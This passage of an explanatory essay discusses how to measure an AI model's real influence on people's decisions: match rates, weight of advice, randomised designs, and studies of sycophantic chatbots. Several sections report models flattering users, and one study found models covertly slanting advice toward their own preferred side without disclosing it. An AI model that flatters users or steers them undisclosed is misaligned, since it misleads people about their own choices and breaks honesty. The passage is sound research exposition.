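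The low stakes of the conflicts studied also limit the evidence of harm. In an earlier version of the *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and ambiguous ones so that participants' beliefs could change. A chatbot might have less influence on someone whose mind is made up about a serious dispute, but it could do much more damage if it did influence them.

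All these conversations were short, and the researchers assigned them. Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus to participants whose chats were engaged and on topic, so people may have considered objections more carefully than they would at home. The group without a chat also had less time to reconsider, although longer chats did not narrow the gap more than shorter ones. The researchers told the chatbot that it was part of a study and that it should be brief, but these instructions seem to have mattered little, because removing either one barely changed how sycophantic its first replies were.

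Longer use may have effects that don't appear in a single chat. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one lasting three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If the nurse got used to a chatbot that always understood her, talking to her sceptical colleague might feel like too much effort. That would affect whom she asked about later decisions, even if the chatbot had no effect on this one.

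Participants also had only one conversation with one chatbot before making their choice, so they couldn't look for an answer they liked better. At home, someone who dislikes a reply can ask again and remember only the most encouraging version. In effect, this makes an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the more sycophantic chatbot did almost nothing to bring people closer together.

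## How to measure an assistant's real influence

Someone who keeps asking a chatbot until it approves of her plan will agree with its last answer, even if the chatbot never affected what she did. Researchers therefore need to distinguish the match rate, which is how often final decisions agree with the advice, from influence, which is the difference between what people do with the assistant and what they would have done without it. Researchers can easily count matches, but they can't observe influence directly in one person, because she either consulted the assistant before deciding or didn't.

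### Agreement, change and influence

Suppose 200 users each tell an assistant about a choice they already favour. It agrees with 160 of them, who all keep their choice. It disagrees with the other 40, and 10 of them switch. Final decisions match the advice in 170 cases (85%), but only 10 people (5%) changed their choice. If nobody had read the advice, 80% of decisions would still have matched it.

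Now suppose that 20 of the 40 ask again, get agreement this time, and keep their choice. Of the other 20, 5 switch.

| | Everyone asks once | 20 users ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Heard agreement the first time and kept their choice | 160 | 160 |
| Asked again, heard agreement and kept their choice | 0 | 20 |
| Heard disagreement and switched | 10 | 5 |
| Heard disagreement and kept their choice | 30 | 15 |
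| Match rate, using the last answer | 85% | 92.5% |
| Changed their decision | 5% | 2.5% |

Asking again raised the match rate but halved the number of changed decisions. A company that tracked only the match rate would think its assistant had become more influential.

Counting changed decisions also misses people who kept their choice because the assistant reassured them. In the version where everyone asks once, suppose 24 of the 160 who heard agreement would otherwise have worried for another week and dropped their plans. If the 10 who switched would otherwise have kept their choice, the assistant influenced 34 people in total, or 17%.

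A simple experiment would not reveal all of this. With the assistant, 190 of the 200 keep their choice (95%). In a similar group without it, 176 would keep theirs (88%). The difference is only 7 percentage points because the people who switched partly cancel out those who would otherwise have dropped their plans. From those two percentages alone, researchers could conclude only that the assistant influenced between 7% and 17% of users.

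Researchers could learn more by having everyone write a question, generating a reply to each, and showing a random half of the people their replies. They would then know who in the other half would have heard agreement and who would have heard disagreement. In this example, agreement raises the share who keep their choice from 85% to 100%, and disagreement lowers it from 100% to 75%. Writing a question may itself make people reconsider, so the experiment should also include some people who write nothing.

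### What the weight of advice misses

The weight of advice compares a person's answers before and after they receive advice. It is the distance they move toward the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and their first answer. It works best when the advice is some distance from the first answer, which is unusual with an agreeable assistant.

This measure is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, because keeping that answer and following the advice then look the same. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, had to exclude 2.33% of answers for this reason. The share was small because the advice came from a pool of other people's estimates. Among the 200 users, the same rule would exclude the 160 who heard agreement, including the 24 who were reassured by it.

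For choices between options, researchers often use the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) likewise analysed reliance only where the first answer and the advice differed. Counting only disagreements is sensible for testing whether people can recognise good advice, but it hides the effect of asking the AI again. Suppose 40 people hear the AI disagree with them. If they all ask only once and 10 switch, the switch fraction is 25%. If 20 of them ask again and the AI's last answer agrees with them, they drop out of the calculation. If 5 of the remaining 20 switch, the fraction is still 25%, even though the number of people who switch has fallen from 10 to 5.

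Weight of advice is also misleading when the advice is close to the first answer. Say the nurse thinks a flat will cost 1,200 a month and the chatbot says 1,210. She then remembers the heating bill and settles on 1,250. Her weight of advice is 5, although the chatbot had nothing to do with the change. If it had said 1,400, the same change would have given a weight of 0.25.

Many researchers clip such values, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this can distort the average. If the nurse ignores the figure of 1,210 and is equally likely to raise or lower her own by 50, her weights would be 5 and −5, which correctly average to zero. After clipping, they become 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so she appears to give the advice half the weight.

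Researchers can also pool the data from many rounds and calculate one weight for all of them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports both this pooled weight and an average of the separate ratios. The pooled method counts each round in proportion to the squared distance between the first answer and the advice, so advice 50 units away counts a hundred times as much as advice 5 units away. The averaging method left out advice less than 5 units away, clipped the remaining ratios and averaged them for each participant. Both methods are valid, but pooling will make people look more persuadable if they follow distant advice more than near advice.

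The weight of advice also doesn't measure changes in confidence. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) had people assign probabilities to the possible answers, and measured how far advice changed the whole distribution, which they call the influence of advice. When a good advisor largely agreed with them, people hardly changed their best guesses but became significantly more confident. This measure would register a change if the nurse still expected to pay 1,200 but now thought there was an 80% chance, instead of 50%, that the rent would be within 100 of that.

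More confidence may help someone who was too hesitant, but people are typically overconfident to begin with, and Soll and colleagues found that agreement can make this worse. For a decision such as the nurse's, researchers could ask how likely she thinks she is to be glad she moved, and record what she stops checking. If the chatbot's encouragement leads her to resign before she has visited a flat, it has affected her even if she was always going to move.

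### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight doesn't show how many people ignored the advice, adopted it or moved part of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that separates these responses. In the first stage, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they choose how far to move. The average weight is then

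share who adopt + (share who compromise × average weight among those who compromise)

The model estimates how the advisor, the distance of the advice and other factors affect each stage, so it can show whether an assistant persuades more people to consider its advice or moves the same people further. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment by Logg and colleagues (2019) and found that people had given algorithms more weight because they more often adopted the advice outright, not because they moved further when they compromised. They also reanalysed the experiment by Schultze and colleagues on distances between capitals and found that the low weight on very near advice came mainly from people who did not change their answer.

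*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applies this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. It counts any partial move toward the advice as a compromise, which covers much more than averaging the two opinions equally. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

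Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) describe a similar two-stage process in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*. Participants made judgments, for example about which city a photograph showed or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people. The advice was the same under both labels. People changed their answers in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. The label affected whether they changed their answers, but those who did used both kinds of advice in much the same way. People changed their answers more often after advice labelled as AI on three of the four tasks, and after advice labelled as human on the sarcasm task, which matched their beliefs about who would do better.

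A yes-or-no decision such as the nurse's may involve only the first stage. But she could compromise by asking for a later start date or taking a short contract first, so a study that recorded only whether she moved would miss some of the advice's effect.

### Fitting a regression instead

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose to estimate the weight with a regression, a statistical model fitted to all the answers at once. The basic equation, as Rebholz (2023) writes it out, is

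final answer = w × advice + (1 − w) × first answer + error

The weight w can vary between people, questions and advisors. The equation never divides by the distance between the advice and the first answer, so advice close to the first answer no longer produces enormous values. When the two are equal, the calculation still works, but that case provides no information about w. The method can also give each advisor a separate weight, which would help when someone asks both a chatbot and a colleague.

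A regression can still make an accurate AI look more influential than it was. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In their regression, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. But an expert who looks at an image again may get closer to the truth without help. If the AI is also close to the truth, part of that improvement will appear in the regression as the AI's influence.

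The same problem affects their count of harmful advice. In about 7% of cases, experts had been right on their own but followed the AI to a wrong answer. All of them had the AI in the second round, so we can't tell how many would have changed a correct estimate without it. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have provided a comparison.

Varying the advice at random avoids this difficulty. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this in part, shifting half of their advice by a fifth of the scale, sometimes towards the correct answer and sometimes away from it. A random shift could not have affected what else the participants noticed about a photograph.

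### Asking for a first answer changes the result

Most of these measures require people to answer before they see advice, but answering first affects how they use the advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who answered before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes a study in which 605 people guessed a person's age from a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years. The advice was the median guess of a separate group. People who saw it before guessing were less confident in it, and their answers were less often close to it. They seem to have started from the suggested age and adjusted it up or down, which Rader and colleagues call pushing away. In another study, people who saw the advice first were more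 likely to judge it unfavourably and look for further clues.

A larger experiment, with 1,232 people, included some bad advice, such as saying that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. The bad advice swayed people much more if they hadn't yet made their own guess. Those who guessed first were more accurate overall, but both groups did better than people who got no advice.

A standard judge-advisor experiment may therefore overstate how closely ordinary users follow sound advice and understate how much bad advice misleads them. Chatbot users rarely write down an answer before they ask. The nurse falls between the two groups because she leans strongly toward one answer but has never had to commit to it in writing. Researchers could ask only a random half of participants for a first answer, or ask everyone weeks earlier, with the question mixed in among others.

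Researchers can also measure influence without asking for a first answer. Suppose one randomly assigned group reads advice that a man in a photograph is 45, and another reads that he is 35. If their final guesses average 42 and 38, the 10-year difference in the advice produced a 4-year difference in the answers, which is a weight of 0.4. This method gives an average for the group but can't identify who ignored the advice.

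### Access, content and sycophancy

An assistant's influence could mean the effect of having an assistant, of what it recommends, or of how far it adapts to its user, and each needs its own experiment.

| Effect | What to vary at random | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an assistant | Whether people can use it for the decision | People who decide without it, with as much time and their usual other sources |
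| Content of the advice | Which option or considerations the reply supports, whatever the user's leaning | People who discuss the same decision with the same assistant but get no recommendation |
| Degree of sycophancy | How far the reply shifts towards the user's leaning | People whose assistant has the same information but gives the same advice whichever way they lean |

Not everyone who has access to an assistant will use it, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Researchers should therefore compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. If access raises the share of people who go ahead with a plan by 6 percentage points, and 60% of those with access use the assistant, the effect among users is about 10 points, assuming access doesn't affect non-users. The control group should be free to ask friends or search the web, as they would if the assistant didn't exist.

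Testing the content of advice is harder for real decisions, because it would be wrong to recommend a bad move to randomly chosen people. Researchers could instead vary which true and relevant points the assistant raises. In a study of nurses considering a job at another hospital, half might read about rents nearby and the other half about the hospital's staff turnover. Both groups could receive the full list of points before signing anything.

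To isolate sycophancy, a study must compare replies that differ only in how they respond to the user's leaning. One way would be to remove the leaning, such as the nurse's "I'm pretty sure I should take it", from one group's messages before they reach the model. She would still leave out the night shifts, but that would affect both groups equally. Conlon and Schwardmann had a group with no chat and groups with two levels of flattery, so they could measure the effects of access and of extra sycophancy, but they had no assistant without sycophancy.

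Tests that involve only models can't measure any of these effects. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the usual methods, such as giving the model an invented user profile or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies in the review measured how people perceived the sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues recommend calling the result "response alignment" or "agreeableness bias" unless people took part. A high score on such tests shows that an assistant adapts its answers to users, which is a reason to test whether users then act differently.

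### When the assistant pushes its own answer

An assistant that agrees with a user may be flattering her, or it might have given the same answer to someone who leaned the other way. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in six models, using 220 questions without a correct answer. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and how much authority AI should have.

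In one study, researchers first made each model choose a side on a question. In new conversations, they asked it for help with the same question, once for a user who leaned towards its side and once for a user who leaned against it. Two other models scored each reply from −4 (strong support for the opposite side) to +4 (strong support for the side the model had chosen).

When replies to two users with opposite leanings are scored, the average shows how much the model's own preference affects its advice, and half the difference shows how much the user's leaning does. If the replies score +3 and −1, the average is 1 and half the difference is 2, so the user's leaning has more effect. A model that only flatters would score +4 and −4, while one that gives everyone its own answer would score +4 both times.

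When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models to argue a particular side, all of them argued either side at nearly full strength. The models differed much more in the advice they gave. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to favour its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. All the models pushed their own side hardest on moral dilemmas.

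Users would often not have known from a reply that the model favoured one side. When they presented a question as hypothetical and leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when they leaned towards it. Across both groups, 85% of these critical replies did not present any view as the model's own. The model disclosed its view somewhat more often when users said they faced the decision themselves, but still in only 15% of replies.

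Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. They could use it to detect which side a model had chosen, even when its advice followed the user. In two of the three, changing that activity reversed the advice. This is good evidence that the model's chosen side affected its advice and didn't merely coincide with it.

The study had no human users, so it shows that models slant their advice but not that anyone acts on it. Its questions were also not much like the nurse's. Yang and colleagues found that most models gave way on personal choices when users insisted. But the results still affect how researchers should look for influence, because flattery and steering show up differently in people's decisions.

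Suppose that without an assistant, 80% of people who lean towards moving do move, as do 20% of those who lean against it. The two groups are the same size, so half the people move overall.

| | Lean towards moving | Lean against moving | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Assistant that flatters | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
| Assistant that favours moving | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |

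Researchers need to know people's leanings beforehand and report both the averages and the gap. They would miss the flattering assistant completely if they compared only averages, and the assistant that steers everyone towards moving if they compared only the gap.

### Letting users choose and ask again

Giving everyone one reply from one assistant makes an experiment tidier, but it measures the effect of that reply rather than the effect of an assistant that people can question, replace or ask again. If the researchers in the earlier example had prevented users from asking again, they would have found that 5% changed their decision, compared with 2.5% when people used the assistant in their own way.

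Leaving out the people who ask again doesn't solve this, because they differ from the rest, probably in wanting a particular answer more. It would also spoil the comparison with people who have no assistant, since that group would still include people who would have asked again if they had one.

Researchers should instead assign access at random, let people use it as they like, and record what they do. The record would need to include:

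- which advisors people considered and which they consulted;
- the exact wording of each question, including any edits;
- every reply, including those that people regenerated or abandoned;
- new chats and other assistants;
- the reply they relied on, and when they decided.

People would have to agree to this, and some will behave differently because they know someone is watching. That distorts the results less than preventing the behaviour would.

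Researchers can also study the effect of this freedom by making some options easier than others. They might let half the users regenerate a reply immediately and make the rest wait a day. If fewer people in the first group changed their minds after an unwelcome answer, easy re-asking would be part of the reason.

A similar approach works for the choice of advisor. Researchers could ask participants whether they would prefer an encouraging advisor or a critical one, then assign them one at random. This would show whether encouragement affects people who seek it differently from people who don't. Someone who prefers the encouraging advisor may already have made up her mind, in which case its advice would change little.

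### Do people follow personal advice from AI?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tracked people for longer than most studies do. Most of the 2,302 participants, all in Britain, spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest with it. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed its advice.

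Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The rate stayed above 60% even for very serious problems and high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues describe this as substantial influence on behaviour.

The 75.6% is the share of people whose actions matched the advice, including any who would have acted that way anyway. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would count as following the chatbot's advice if it told her to go and she went. The 16-point gap between the personal advice group and the hobby group doesn't measure influence either. The hobby group reported on different advice about different activities, so it doesn't show what people would have done without the personal advice. The gap could arise because people choose personal problems that they already intend to do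 something about.

A better method would be to ask people beforehand what they plan to do, then compare how many take a particular step with and without advice to take it. If 60% of people saw a doctor after the chatbot suggested it, and 50% of similar people did so without the suggestion, then the suggestion led about 10 in every 100 people to go, assuming it didn't discourage anyone from going.

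In a cleaner comparison within the same study, Luettgau and colleagues randomly chose whether the chatbot could see participants' personal details and answers to earlier questions. Giving it access raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. Both groups discussed personal matters, so the difference must come from this access, but it doesn't necessarily show that the chatbot had more influence. A chatbot that knows more about someone may also be better at recommending what she was going to do anyway.

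People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This hints at real influence, since few people already plan to do something that surprises them. Whether people followed the advice was not clearly related to the overall level of sycophancy, but it was related to flattery in a later exploratory analysis. Luettgau and colleagues caution that such links may not be causal, because people shape their own conversations. Someone determined to act might both invite flattery and follow the advice.

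Following advice also didn't mean that the advice helped. Well-being was slightly lower immediately after a personal discussion than after one about a hobby, and the groups didn't clearly differ at the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Those who followed advice may have been more ready to make changes. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how either group would have felt without one.

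All the reports of following advice came from the participants themselves, who may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Researchers could check some decisions against records, such as whether the nurse changed jobs.

### What conversation logs can show

Companies have records of millions of real requests, made outside the artificial conditions of an experiment. These records can show how people word their questions, what the assistant recommends, and whether people argue with it, but they usually end before the person makes a decision.

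*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on a search of 317 stored conversations, which found 67 separate cases of people seeking help with a purchase, mostly accommodation and travel. In 52 of them, the assistant suggested options or places to buy, but the user sent another message about the same purchase in only 18. No user said they had bought something, committed to buying it or given up the idea.

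People may have bought things despite these zeros, since someone who finds a hotel through a chatbot has no reason to go back and report the booking. The nurse's conversation would look much the same whether she accepted the job, turned it down or forgot about it.

Even the number of follow-up messages depends on whether off-topic ones count. Of the 67 conversations, 23 had a later message from the user, but in 5 of these it was about something else. Tannenbaum works for a company that studies how brands appear in AI answers, and its collection is not a random sample. A single AI assistant labelled the conversations, and no human independently checked the labels. The exact percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere, but other collections probably also lack records of what users decided.

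Researchers can ask people about their decisions directly in a survey, but surveys have a different weakness. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. That figure counts everyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't show how often a conversation leads to a purchase. If each conversation had a 2% chance of leading to one, independently of the others, 57% of people would have bought something after 42 conversations. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether the recommendation was the reason for their purchase.

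Logs are a poor guide to advisor shopping too. A log may show that someone regenerated a reply, but not that she opened a new chat under another account, tried a different company's model or rang her sister. Tannenbaum's data didn't identify which conversations came from the same person.

Logs are much more useful when combined with an experiment. A company could randomly give users one of two versions of an assistant, one more sycophantic than the other, and a month later ask those who agreed to take part what they had decided. The company could see from the logs how they used the advice, and random assignment would let it tell whether the version affected their decisions.

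### Whether the influence is an improvement

Measuring an assistant's influence doesn't show whether that influence leaves people better off. For questions with a correct answer, researchers can check accuracy. Other questions need a different standard, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests using deliberative polls for political opinions. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. The organisers record the citizens' opinions before and after. If talking to a chatbot moves people in the same direction as this process, its influence is more likely to be the kind they would endorse.

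Hewitt and colleagues tested six models with 4,088 Americans, using 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls on subjects such as taxes, voting and the regulation of chatbots. About three-quarters of the participants talked to a chatbot about one of these subjects, and the rest talked to one about travel.

The control group matters because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants who discussed politics changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points in either direction, and those who discussed AI policy changed theirs by 1.30. Some of this change would have happened without the discussions. But average opinions in these two groups also moved in directions that matched the earlier polls, while the control group, which discussed travel, showed no clear sign of this.

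The travel group was a third the size of the other, so a similar pattern would have been harder to detect there. A clear link in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the two differ. The result is still better evidence than participants' own reports, in which 44% said the chatbot had changed their views, since people may not know what changed them.

Deliberation in the earlier polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbot conversations did not. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. An assistant can therefore move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation without people hearing from someone who disagrees.

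Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they accept that a chatbot could produce the same changes by worse means. Their standard also applies to groups, so an assistant could move a group's average in the right direction while misleading many of its members.

The nearest equivalent to a deliberative poll on whether the nurse should move might be to have a random group of nurses with similar offers talk at length to people who had moved and people who had stayed. We could then compare their decisions with those of nurses who asked a chatbot. If many more of the chatbot group accepted, that would be a reason to be suspicious of the chatbot's encouragement. It wouldn't settle whether this nurse was right to go, which depends partly on how much she values living near her sister.
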